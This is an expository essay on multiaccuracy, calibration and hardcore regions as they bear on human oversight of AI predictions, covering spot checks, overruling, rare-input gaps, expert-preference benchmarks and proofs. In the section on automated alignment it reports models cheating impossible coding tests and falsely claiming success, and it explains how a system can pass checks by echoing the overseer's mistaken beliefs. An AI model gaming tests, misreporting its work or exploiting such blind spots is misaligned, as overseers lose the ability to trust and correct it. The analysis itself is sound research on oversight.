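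These judges see one answer per question. A judge who asked the same question twice would get different answers from the coin-tosser half the time, and so catch it. A system that tosses one coin per question and remembers the result would pass this check. Casacuberta and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the lemma changes little if the predictor must always answer 0 or 1, so randomness is not essential.

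### A predictor that passes every test and is useless

In the list example, the judges have no information about the truth, so passing their tests is no evidence of accuracy. In 2026 Casacuberta and colleagues found a case in which the judges do have some information about the truth, but a predictor with no such information still passes all their tests.

Each input is a row of yes-or-no marks, with all combinations equally likely. A judge may compute any function of the marks before the last, but it cannot see the last one. The truth is the majority of the hidden mark and two visible ones. The predictor reverses the hidden mark, then takes the majority of the same three.

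| Visible marks | Hidden mark | Truth | Predictor | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Either | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Both no | Either | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One of each | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One of each | No | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

A judge who repeats one of the two visible marks is right on three quarters of the inputs, so its correlation with the truth (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) is 1/2. The predictor passes every test with a discrepancy of exactly zero, because it has the same average as the truth when the hidden mark is not visible. Yet it is right on only half the inputs. Whether it answers yes or no, the truth is yes exactly half the time, so no one using only its outputs can beat chance by reversing, rescaling or otherwise processing them.

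A spot check does not reveal the problem. The judge who repeats a visible mark agrees with both the truth and this predictor on 75% of inputs, so it accepts answers from a perfect system and a useless one equally often. The predictor is wrong on every input where the visible marks differ, which is the hardcore region for this truth, and right on all the others.

The theorem applies only to people who see the predictor's output and not the input. Anyone who sees the input can ignore the predictor and use a visible mark. The regularity lemma's own algorithm would not build this predictor, because it combines only judges from C, and none of them sees the hidden mark. The predictor it builds for this truth would be close to 1 when both visible marks are yes, close to 0 when both are no, and close to 1/2 otherwise. A system can pass the tests and still be useless in this particular way, but only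 if it can determine the hidden mark and uses it backwards.

The judges in this example lack information, whereas those in the hardcore lemma lack computing power. Another theorem in the same paper covers limited computing power, using a function that no judge in C can tell apart from coin tosses. Such a function exists under standard cryptographic assumptions when the judges are efficient programs. The answers are now probabilities, obtained by averaging one judge's verdict with the random-looking function. An answer is certain when the two agree and a toss-up when they differ. The predictor averages the same verdict with the reverse of the random-looking function, so it is certain exactly where the answer is a toss-up and gives 1/2 exactly where the answer is certain. If the judge says yes and no equally often, its verdicts again have a correlation of about 1/2 with the truth, and the predictor's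 outputs again have almost no correlation with it.

### Why the threshold is one half

These examples can be explained geometrically. We can write the answers to all the inputs as a row of +1s and −1s, and do the same for the predictor and each judge. The correlation of two rows is the average of the products of their matching entries. Rows that disagree on half their entries have zero correlation, so they are perpendicular as vectors. Multiaccuracy requires only that the truth and the predictor have the same correlation with every judge. It does not limit how far they differ in directions perpendicular to all the judges.

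If a truth and a predictor are perpendicular, we can build a third row halfway between them by switching half of the truth's entries on which the two disagree. The new row differs from each of them on a quarter of the entries, so its correlation with each is 1/2. A judge whose verdicts match this row cannot tell the truth and the predictor apart. In the majority example, either of the visible marks is such a row.

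This cannot happen once a judge does better. A judge with correlation α is wrong on a fraction (1 − α)/2 of the inputs. Since the predictor passes the judge's test, the judge also disagrees with the predictor on about that fraction. The truth and the predictor can then differ on at most 1 − α of the inputs, so the predictor's correlation is at least 2α − 1, minus a small allowance for the tolerance. If some judge is right on 90% of the inputs, α is 0.8, and every predictor that passes the tests is right on at least about 80%. Trevisan and colleagues had noted the same factor of two in 2009, when they observed that the average size of the residue is at most about twice the error rate of the best judge. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that the bound is tight at α = 1/2, and that also requiring calibration removes the loss.

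### Kosoy's optimal estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, arrived at nearly the same condition by asking what probability someone with limited computing power should give to a mathematical statement. In the opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten-to-one odds that the number is not prime. The number is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. Together with the frequency of primes near that size, these facts give a probability of about 22% that it is prime, which makes the bet attractive. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the uncertainty came entirely from a lack of computation.

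Kosoy's formal version considers a family of questions with a probability distribution over them, and algorithms that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An *optimal polynomial-time estimator* P is an algorithm of this kind whose mean squared error is as low as that of any other, up to an amount that vanishes as the problems get larger. Kosoy compares this to finding the point in a plane nearest to a point outside it. The line joining the two is perpendicular to the plane, and the corresponding statement for estimators is

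E[(P(x) − g(x)) S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0, for every bounded polynomial-time S.

This is the test from the regularity lemma, with S as the judge and the negated residue as the part perpendicular to all judges. Kosoy proves that the two definitions are nearly equivalent. An estimator that passes every test has the least squared error, and the converse holds with the square root of the original tolerance. The same square root appears in the step count above. If some test fails by ε, a small shift lowers the squared error by ε², so an estimator whose error is within ε² of the minimum fails no test by more than ε.

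In the simplest example in Kosoy's paper, the truth looks random. The example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a secret string of bits, publishes the function's output for it, and asks whether the secret has an odd number of 1s in some randomly chosen positions. If the function gives a different output for every input, the best polynomial-time estimate of the probability that the answer is yes is the constant 1/2, although the person who picked the secret always knows the answer.

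Unlike the tests in the 2009 lemma, Kosoy's S takes the estimate P(x) as well as the input, so it can detect errors within level sets, and the useless predictor of the majority example would fail. The estimator and the tests are also both limited to polynomial time, whereas the lemma's predictor is larger than its tests by a definite factor. Kosoy's guarantee concerns the limit of ever larger problems. It implies nothing about any particular number plate, because an algorithm can always store the answers to a finite list of questions. The guarantee is also about averages, so an optimal estimator may do badly on questions that the distribution rarely produces. The regularity lemma is an average-case result too, but its tolerance and step count are definite numbers.

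In exchange, Kosoy shows that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are approximately calibrated: among questions whose estimates fall in a given band, such as 70–80%, the average estimate differs from the true share of yes answers by at most the square root of ε/α, where ε is the vanishing error and α is the share of questions in the band. With ε = 0.0001, that is one percentage point for a band that covers every question and ten points for a band that covers 1% of them. Estimates for mutually exclusive events add, and estimates for events that are independent in a suitable sense multiply. Conditional estimates also behave properly, and if a false assumption is hard enough to refute, they give definite answers to questions about what would follow from it.

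Such estimators do not always exist. Kosoy proves that every problem has one if the algorithm may use a short hint that depends on the size of the problem but not on the question, and if the error need only vanish in a weak averaged sense. The hint is the best short program for problems of that size, and finding it may be impractical or even impossible. The algorithm needs no hint if it can generate typical questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers, because it can then try every short program on the generated questions and use the one with the smallest squared error. Kosoy shows that some other problems have no optimal estimator without a hint.

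## The view that passing every bounded test is good enough

Some theorists hold that a predictor is good enough if nobody with limited computing power can tell its answers from true ones, even though a predictor that passes every test in C can be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues, who devised the medical board audit described earlier, make the fullest case for this view. They start by asking what a probability means for one person, since a patient either survives five years or doesn't, and nobody can rerun those years to count how often it happens. If half of all patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, in a pattern that no efficient observer can detect, they accept 1/2 as the best feasible estimate for everyone. They compare a predictor of this kind to a scientific hypothesis that no observation can refute.

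Defenders of this view concede that the hypothesis may still be wrong. An unnoticed error still harms the patient, so failing to notice it is a weak defence. A better defence is that, measured against real outcomes, an overseer limited to C could not have made fewer mistakes by deciding alone.

### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee requires a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated. Let ε be the tolerance of the tests and κ the calibration error, meaning the average gap between a prediction and the share of questions given that prediction whose answer is 1. The rounded predictor answers yes when p is at least 0.5 and no otherwise. Its share of right answers is at most 3ε + κ below that of any judge in C. If ε and κ are both 0.01, no judge in C beats the rounded predictor by more than four percentage points.

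Casacuberta and colleagues prove this in two steps, one for each condition. A judge c is right on a share of inputs equal to

1/2 + E[(2c(x) − 1)(g(x) − 1/2)],

where 2c(x) − 1 is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Because p is multiaccurate, replacing g with p changes this by at most 3ε. After the replacement, the expression cannot exceed 1/2 + E|p(x) − 1/2|, a value the judge reaches only by siding with the predictor everywhere. So if some judge does well, the predictions must often be far from 1/2.

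When a predictor is calibrated, its confident predictions are usually correct. Rounding its predictions to 0 or 1 gives wrong answers on an average share E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))] of inputs, the same quantity that set the size of the hardcore region. The rounded predictor is therefore right on a share 1/2 + E|p(x) − 1/2| of inputs, or at most κ less if the predictor is only roughly calibrated. In the running example, where p(x) is 0.95 on 600 inputs and 0.5 on 400, this share is the 77% found earlier.

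Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is enough alone. The forecaster who always gives the yearly average is calibrated, and the uninformative predictor built from the majority function is multiaccurate.

Adding calibration takes little extra work. The usual algorithm alternates between correcting the predictor against a failed test and recalibrating it, and both steps lower the squared error. Kanade shows that recalibrating lowers it by at least the square of the calibration error, apart from a small rounding error. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, implemented their version in fewer than 100 lines of Python. In preliminary experiments, it did about as well as the best linear predictor trained for each of several measures of error, and sometimes better.

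### When mistakes have different costs

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in many decisions some mistakes are worse than others. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an estimated probability that a person has an infectious disease, which might inform a decision about whether they may go for a stroll or go to work in a nursing home. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that serves a whole family of such decisions, each with its own loss function. For each loss function, someone who acts as if the predicted probabilities were true does at least as well as the best rule in C for that loss, up to a small error.

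Suppose that in the running example a wrong yes has a loss of 9 and a wrong no has a loss of 1. Saying yes then minimizes expected loss only when the probability is at least 0.9. An overseer who follows the predictor says yes to the 600 inputs at 0.95 and no to the other 400. The 30 wrong yeses add 270 and the 200 wrong noes add 200, for a total loss of 470. Saying no to everything gives a loss of 770, and saying yes to everything gives a loss of 2,070.

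Gopalan, Hu and colleagues explain why this works by imagining a world in which outcomes are random draws from the predictor's probabilities. In that world, acting on the predictor is the best anyone can do. A test can measure the loss from following any rule in C. If the tests cannot distinguish the imagined world from the real one, each rule has about the same loss in both, and so does acting on the predictor. Acting on the predictor therefore does about as well as any rule in C, or better, in the real world too. Matching the loss of each rule in C is a form of multiaccuracy, and matching the loss of acting on the predictor follows from calibration.

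For rules that answer yes or no, those two conditions cover every bounded loss function that depends only on the decision and the outcome. For rules that output a number, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues show that a multicalibrated predictor handles all convex loss functions that don't change too steeply, but can fail for non-convex ones. It can also do worse than a rule that applies a cut-off to the output of a member of C.

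A predictor can be this useful and still fail the simplest test. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the true answers are yes and half are no, in a pattern that no rule in C can distinguish from coin tosses. Predicting 1/2 everywhere already does as well as any of these rules, and moving a prediction towards the true answer can only help. A predictor that outputs 1 when the answer is yes and 1/2 when it is no therefore does at least as well as every rule in C. Someone who noticed the pattern in its predictions could recover every answer, but the average prediction is 3/4 although only half the answers are yes, so the predictor fails the test that selects every input.

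A system that fails a test may therefore have more information than its judges but report it badly. The tests matter instead because they make the system's probabilities a reliable forecast of the loss from acting on them. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a predictor correctly forecasts how much better or worse each rule in C will do than acting on the predictor, then the predictor must satisfy versions of multiaccuracy and calibration suited to that loss.

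### Overruling the system

An overseer who replaces all the system's answers with verdicts from a rule in C gains at most 3ε + κ in accuracy. This does not show that the overseer should never intervene, because people usually overrule a system on only some questions, and calibration plus multiaccuracy does not bound the gain from doing that.

Suppose half of the questions are about drug doses and half are about other things. A rule in C can detect only which half a question belongs to. The system predicts 0.6 and 0.4 equally often in each half.

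| Questions | Share of yeses where p = 0.6 | Share of yeses where p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 40% | 60% |
| Everything else | 80% | 20% |
| Both together | 60% | 40% |

The bottom row shows that the system is calibrated. It is also multiaccurate, because the average prediction and the share of yeses are both 50% in each half. The rounded system is right on 60% of all questions, and no rule in C gets above 50% on its own. But an overseer who reverses the system's answers on drug doses raises its accuracy on them from 40% to 60%, and overall accuracy to 70%.

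Multicalibration closes this gap because it applies the tests inside each level set. Among the questions at 0.6, the answer would then have to be yes for about 60% of those on drug doses. If a predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance ε, reversing its rounded answers on any set that a rule in C picks out gains at most 2ε. So when an overseer in C disagrees with such a system often enough for the tolerance not to matter, the system is right in at least about half of the disagreements. This is the strongest case for deferring to the system, and it requires the more demanding condition.

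### Where the guarantee stops

The tests need true answers, which can come late or only for some inputs. The medical board learns them after five years. Lenders learn whether an applicant will repay only if they make the loan, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that a group whose members rarely received loans may supply too few examples for the guarantee to mean much. If the tests use the overseer's own verdicts instead of the outcomes, a system can pass by copying the overseer's mistakes, as it can in a spot check.

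The guarantee also holds only on average over one distribution of inputs. In the running example, 30 of the 600 inputs at 0.95 have the answer no, and no rule in C can pick them out. If the mix of questions changed so that these exceptions came up twenty times as often, there would be 600 noes for every 570 yeses. The system would still answer yes to all of them, and a judge who always said no would be right more often. Testing the predictor on the old mix would not reveal this problem.

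Costs can shift in the same way. Suppose a mistake on one of the exceptions costs 100 and any other mistake costs 1. In the 0.95 group, the rounded system makes 30 mistakes at a total cost of 3,000, while a judge who always says no makes 570 mistakes at a total cost of 570. An overseer who knows the cost of a wrong yes can require a probability of at least 0.99 before saying yes, which restores the guarantee. But an overseer who believes that all mistakes cost the same will round at 0.5 and do worse than the judge who always says no. Dwork and colleagues' 2023 work on pseudorandomness and fairness extends omniprediction to costs that depend on the individual case. The tests then have to take those costs into account, so they protect against high-cost mistakes only if a test can detect where those mistakes are.

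Rare inputs escape for a simpler reason. If a group's share of the inputs is smaller than the tolerance, a system can get the whole group wrong and still pass. At a tolerance of 0.01, a system that answers 10,000 questions can get 50 of them wrong, all on one topic, and pass even a test that selects exactly that topic. These questions need not be hard. The overseer might spot each error at a glance, but the test averages over all 10,000 questions, so the errors stay within the tolerance. The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew were only 0.4% of those it had posted.

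What counts as "every test" also depends on the overseer's access to the system. The tests so far use a sample of inputs, outcomes and predictions. A board that can put its own questions to the system is harder to satisfy, because it can ask easy questions whose answers it can check, use those answers to check harder ones, and so on. In their paper on outcome indistinguishability, Dwork and colleagues show that for some truths, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, a predictor that passes such questioning must be nearly as hard to compute as the truth itself. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the systems they audit. The claim that passing every test is good enough is more persuasive when the overseer has this access, because fewer bad systems pass.

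### Tests aimed at rare or costly inputs

Defenders of the view can reply that an overseer need not use one tolerance for everything. If a group makes up a share s of the inputs and its average error must stay below α, the overseer can test that group with a tolerance of αs. For a group that makes up 0.5% of inputs and an error limit of 0.1, the tolerance is 0.0005, twenty times stricter than 0.01.

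An overseer who knows which group matters can test it with little data. Measuring the group's average error to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 known outcomes from that group. A random sample of all inputs would need about 20,000 to include that many, but an overseer who can recognise the group can draw the 100 directly. Safety-critical topics are often recognisable, so the reply is a substantial answer to the rare-set gap.

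It is weaker when nobody knows in advance which rare group is affected and the overseer wants to protect every group that some rule in C can pick out. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs a number of known outcomes that grows as log|C|/(α^5.5 s^1.5), where |C| is the number of rules, α is the permitted error and s is the share of the smallest group covered. Because of the logarithm, this number grows slowly as rules are added. But extending protection from groups of 5% to groups of 0.5% multiplies it by about 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45.

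Later results keep this pattern. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the number of samples that suffices has two parts. One is 1/ε² times the logarithm of the number of groups. The other doesn't depend on the number of groups and grows as 1/ε³ or faster, depending on what is being predicted. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound that already holds for very few groups, so the large sample requirement does not come mainly from having many groups. At a tolerance ε of 0.0005, 1/ε³ is eight billion. Constant factors could change that figure a lot in either direction, but an overseer who has to pay an expert to settle each question will run out of money well before reaching it.

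## The view that a passed spot check shows nothing inside the region

The guarantee for tested predictors depends on someone having the true answers, as the medical board does after five years. An overseer running a spot check has only its own verdicts, and inside a hardcore region those are correct only slightly more often than coin flips. On a more pessimistic view, a passed spot check is therefore no evidence that the system's answers inside the region are right.

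### Pass rates inside the region

Suppose an overseer's verdicts are right on a share 1/2 + γ of the region, with γ = 0.01, and three systems answer the questions there. The first is always right, so the overseer accepts 51% of its answers. The second is always wrong, and the overseer accepts 49% of its answers, because the overseer's own verdict is also wrong on those questions. The third always gives the answer the overseer would have given, so it passes every check even though 49% of its answers are wrong.

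It takes a large sample to tell the always-right system from the always-wrong one. Over n checks, the share of accepted answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The natural cut-off is 50%, which is γ away from each system's expected rate. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and equally often that far below. Keeping the chance of error at 5% for both systems therefore requires

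γ = 1.645/(2√n), or n ≈ 0.68/γ².

For γ = 0.01 this is about 6,800 checks. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two systems are equally likely, and then sees a typical result from 200 checks of the always-right one. They should put the probability that they are checking the always-right system at about 54%.

Real systems are rarely wrong every time, so a more useful comparison is between a system that is always right inside the region and one that is right on 90% of it. If the second system's errors are unrelated to the overseer's, the overseer accepts 51% of answers from the first and 50.8% from the second. This gap is a tenth as wide as the gap between systems that are always right and always wrong, so telling the two systems apart takes a hundred times as many checks.

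| Overseer's edge γ | Checks to tell always right from always wrong | Checks to tell always right from 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 27,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,800 | 680,000 |
| 0.001 | 680,000 | 68 million |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the overseer can draw every question from the region. An ordinary sample also includes questions from outside it. In the running example of 1,000 inputs, the region contains 460, and the overseer's best rule, saying yes to everything, is wrong on 230 inputs.

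| System | Right answers | Answers the overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 770 |
| Right outside the region, wrong inside it | 540 | 770 |
| Right outside the region, coin toss inside it | about 770 | about 770 |
| Overseer's own verdict everywhere | 770 | 1,000 |

The overseer rejects 230 answers from the truthful system and none from the system that echoes the overseer. The truthful system and the one that gets the whole region wrong have the same pass rate, and a larger sample would not help tell them apart because the overseer's edge on the region is exactly zero here. If the edge were 0.01, the two pass rates would differ by 0.92 percentage points, and telling the systems apart would take about 23,000 checks drawn from all the inputs.

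A perfect record is suspicious under these conditions. If the overseer decides each question independently and errs on 23% of them, the chance that a truthful system passes 200 checks in a row is about 2 × 10⁻²³. That chance reaches 5% only if the overseer's error rate is about 1.5% or lower. So 200 straight passes mean either that nearly all the questions were easy for the overseer or that the system's answers follow the overseer's beliefs. In ordinary reviewing, the reviewer may also have read the answer first and gone along with it.

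The system that gets the region wrong is right on only 540 inputs, fewer than the 770 the overseer would get alone. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that no judge in C can do much better than a tested predictor, because that guarantee requires calibration and this system is badly calibrated. The true answer is yes all 230 times the system answers no. Anyone who learned the true answers to a few of those questions would notice, but the overseer's verdicts reveal nothing. The two views therefore share the same mathematics but differ on how often the true answers become available in time to be useful.

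### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a case in which the true answers come too late. They consider a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. The result would be an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if the agents do not sabotage the work.

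Their argument depends on the kind of task. A research task is *crisp* if someone can verify success and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. *Fuzzy* tasks have no clear criteria, but people do some of them well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, for which human judgement is also "systematically flawed".

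An important example is deciding what a test of an AI system shows. Nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead run honesty evaluations or study weaker models, and then somebody has to judge how far the results apply to the possibly dangerous system.

Reviewers are likely to miss mistakes on such tasks, partly because training on human approval favours work that looks right to people. Some mistakes may be unlike any that a human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may hurry when they have a lot of output to check, and some arguments may rely on concepts that no reviewer understands.

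Proponents of this view acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers know these rates because they built the tasks to be impossible, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a fuzzy research question.

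An assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all the risk comes from a single assumption the papers share, the probability is one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will tend towards the second case, because the agents share weights and training data and the human reviewers share biases. The dependence can be hard to find, since a group of papers may be linked even when no two of them are correlated. Spot-checking individual papers does not reveal this problem, because the mistake is in how the assessment combines them.

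In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, deploying a dangerous system could be what exposes an overconfident assessment, so they conclude that agents have to do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

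Bowkis and colleagues do not invoke the hardcore lemma. Treating their hard-to-supervise tasks as a hardcore region is an interpretation, and the two do not match exactly. The lemma requires every question to have a definite true answer, which some fuzzy tasks may lack. Systematically flawed judgement also differs from judgement without signal. If reviewers are wrong on 60% of some recognisable kind of question, anyone who discovers this can reverse their verdicts and be right on 60%. Reversing does not help inside a hardcore region. The always-yes overseer in the running example errs only by saying yes, but always saying no would also be right on half the region.

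The argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* does not need judgement to be as poor as it is in the lemma. Reviewers could keep some skill on every kind of question and still miss the errors that remain after training and review. In that case, though, a large enough group whose mistakes are independent could recover the answer by voting, as in the majority example. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that reviewers share biases, because shared mistakes do not cancel in a vote.

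### Measuring judgement without true answers

Testing whether reviewers' judgements carry any signal on a hard-to-supervise task requires a substitute for the truth. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that are easy for a specialist and hard for everyone else, or finished research whose results the AI has not seen. The benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead uses the preferences of experienced researchers, and measures how well AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research such a researcher prefers.

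The model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, most of them derived from proposals by human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

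Baig and colleagues checked the scores by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time across all the revised scores. Agreement was clear, at 68%, only for revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence.

The benchmark therefore keeps a judgement only if it was made after discussion, with strong confidence, and with the two scores at least two points apart. It also limits how often any one proposal appears. This leaves 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers agree with the label on these pairs an estimated 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

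Of the 19 AI models tested, most did little better than chance. Scores ranged from 41% to 60%, each with a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 60% at its highest reasoning setting, but got 48% with little reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

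Some of the models' errors arose because they often rewarded a proposal for fitting the question closely, although the instructions said not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the pattern looks more like a correctable bias than an absence of signal.

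Whether the human researchers have any signal is harder to determine, because the labels measure agreement and not correctness. If two researchers are each right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53% then means that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means that each is right 87% of the time. Being slightly better than chance barely raises agreement. Two researchers who are each right 51% of the time agree on 50.02% of questions, so agreement close to 50% does not show that their judgement is worthless.

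High agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if the errors are not independent. Two people who share a misconception can agree on a wrong answer, and 77% agreement is possible even if each is right only half the time. The researchers who checked the labels had not discussed the proposals with the original labellers, so the agreement did not come from conversation. But all ten came from two organisations in the same field, and may hold similar views about what good safety research looks like.

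The choice of pairs also limits the evidence. The benchmark leaves out judgements on which researchers agreed about as often as chance would predict, and these are the questions most likely to belong to a hardcore region, if there is one. Matching all 92 labels would show that a model shares experts' confident opinions, but its judgement on other questions would remain unmeasured.

Low agreement does not prove that the questions are hard, either. One reader on the forum LessWrong estimated that each proposal in *TASTE* got about ten minutes of attention, which matches the schedule of two and a half hours for 15 proposals. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to confusing text. More time would presumably resolve many of these. Experiments could settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about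 matters such as whether a technique would work. A further 21% came from researchers weighting or combining importance, novelty and tractability differently, and these disagreements may have no true answer.

Another reader pointed out that the researchers had revised their scores after discussion, whereas the models had no discussion. One author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

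The situation is different when a task has a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing time their experiments needed to reach a given score. Each tested model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate, fixed model wrote the code. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

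This doesn't contradict the results on safety proposals, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Baig and colleagues tested, and designing an experiment is a different skill from ranking proposals. But Sherburn could show that a model did better than the experts, because no expert had to recognise a good decision for it to count. On a benchmark labelled with expert preferences, a model that judges better than the experts loses a point whenever it correctly disagrees with them. It is in the same position as the truthful system in the running example, which the overseer rejects 230 times.

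### Limits on perception and limits on computation

An overseer can also be limited in what it can perceive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) models this limit as a *partition* of an agent's inputs into cells. The agent can tell apart inputs from different cells but not inputs from the same cell. The theory assumes that an input affects an agent's behaviour, including any verdict it gives, only through the input's cell. An evaluator must therefore give the same verdict on any two cases it cannot tell apart.

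Suppose an evaluator can tell red cards from green ones but cannot tell light shades from dark. It holds up a card and accepts any card in return that looks the same to it. Mahran calls this the *echo test*. Someone who cannot tell red from green must respond to both colours the same way, and so fails on at least one of them. Someone whose eyesight is only as good as the evaluator's can pass, and so can someone who sees every shade. A pass on both colours therefore shows that the person can tell red from green, but not whether they can tell light from dark.

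Mahran proves this in general. A passed test certifies a lower bound on the distinctions that a system can draw, never an upper bound, and no test that the evaluator can grade certifies more than the echo test does. Only an evaluator that draws finer distinctions can raise the lower bound, however hard the system is pressed.

Suppose the right answer to a question about a card is yes for light shades and no for dark ones. The evaluator cannot tell apart two cards with opposite answers, so any rule it applies is wrong about one of them. Mahran points out that the evaluator gets no warning of this, because a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator can make the distinctions the task requires.

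This gives a hardcore region much more directly than the lemma does. If a share v of the inputs in a cell have the answer yes, take all the inputs with the less common answer and an equal number with the more common one. Together they make up 2 min(v, 1 − v) of the cell, the same expression as for the level sets of a calibrated predictor. Anyone who sees only which cell an input is in will be right on exactly half of these inputs, however much computing power they have. The earlier majority example, in which the judges could not see the last mark, is one such case.

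The hardcore lemma concerns judges who see the whole input. Someone who reads the number plate 7614829 sees every digit and can tell it from any other plate, so Mahran's theory places no limit on their verdict. They may still not know whether the number is prime, because finding out takes calculation. Mahran's agents can respond to what they perceive by any rule, and Mahran states that the model does not represent whether an agent can compute its reply. The theory also treats the ability to draw a distinction as necessary but not sufficient for a task, since a photocopier would pass an echo test on printed pages without understanding them.

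A spot check can give the same result whether a reviewer lacks information or time. A doctor who reviews a prescription without seeing the patient may be guessing, and so may a mathematician who has an hour to check a long proof. But they need different remedies. The doctor needs new information, which a second doctor with the same notes can't add. Mahran shows that adding an observer sharpens an evaluation only if that observer can distinguish two inputs that no other observer could. Observers who miss different things can together see more than any one of them, so it is useful to choose observers who differ.

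The mathematician already has all the relevant information, since every step of the proof is on the page. More time would help. A larger group of readers might also help, if each is slightly more likely than chance to be right and their mistakes are independent. Someone who had already done the work could help by showing where the difficult steps are and breaking each into pieces small enough to check.

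## The view that proofs and debate give a weak judge its signal back

Someone who tests whether 7,614,829 is prime by dividing it by each prime in turn will find a divisor, 271, on the 58th attempt. If told that the number is 271 × 28,099, the same person can settle the question with one multiplication. On a more hopeful view of oversight, a capable AI system can give its overseer proofs of this kind. Where no short proof exists, a debate between two systems may bring out what the overseer needs to judge the answer.

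### Why the lemma does not cover a judge with a proof

The hardcore lemma bounds judges who see only the input x. Suppose x is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and the question is whether the smaller prime ends in 1 or 3 (yes) or in 7 or 9 (no). The last digit of x does not help. If x ends in 9, the smaller and larger primes end in 1 and 9, 9 and 1, 3 and 3, or 7 and 7, and two of these four combinations give yes. The same is true of the other endings. Nobody has published a fast method for finding the primes on an ordinary computer, or for finding this digit without them. If no such method exists, every judge in C is right about half the time, and the whole set of such numbers is a hardcore region.

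Now suppose the system sends the two primes along with its answer. The judge multiplies them, runs a fast test to confirm that each is prime, and reads the last digit of the smaller one. The judge is then right almost every time. It does not have to trust the system, because a number has only one factorisation into primes and a false one would fail the checks.

The lemma still holds, but a proof w changes the function the judge computes from c(x) to V(x, w). When the input is a number together with its factorisation, the question is easy, so its hardness δ is close to zero and the lemma does not guarantee a hardcore region.

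Proofs also let the judge use tests beyond those that define multiaccuracy. Without a proof, judging a proposed answer is the test A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which a judge in C can compute from x. If each answer comes with a proof, the terms become A(x, 1, w₁) and A(x, 0, w₀), and possibly no judge in C can produce w₁ or w₀ from x. A system can therefore pass every test in C and still fail when the overseer asks for proofs. A bare yes or no gives the overseer nothing to check, so the lemma still applies to spot checks of bare answers.

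P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

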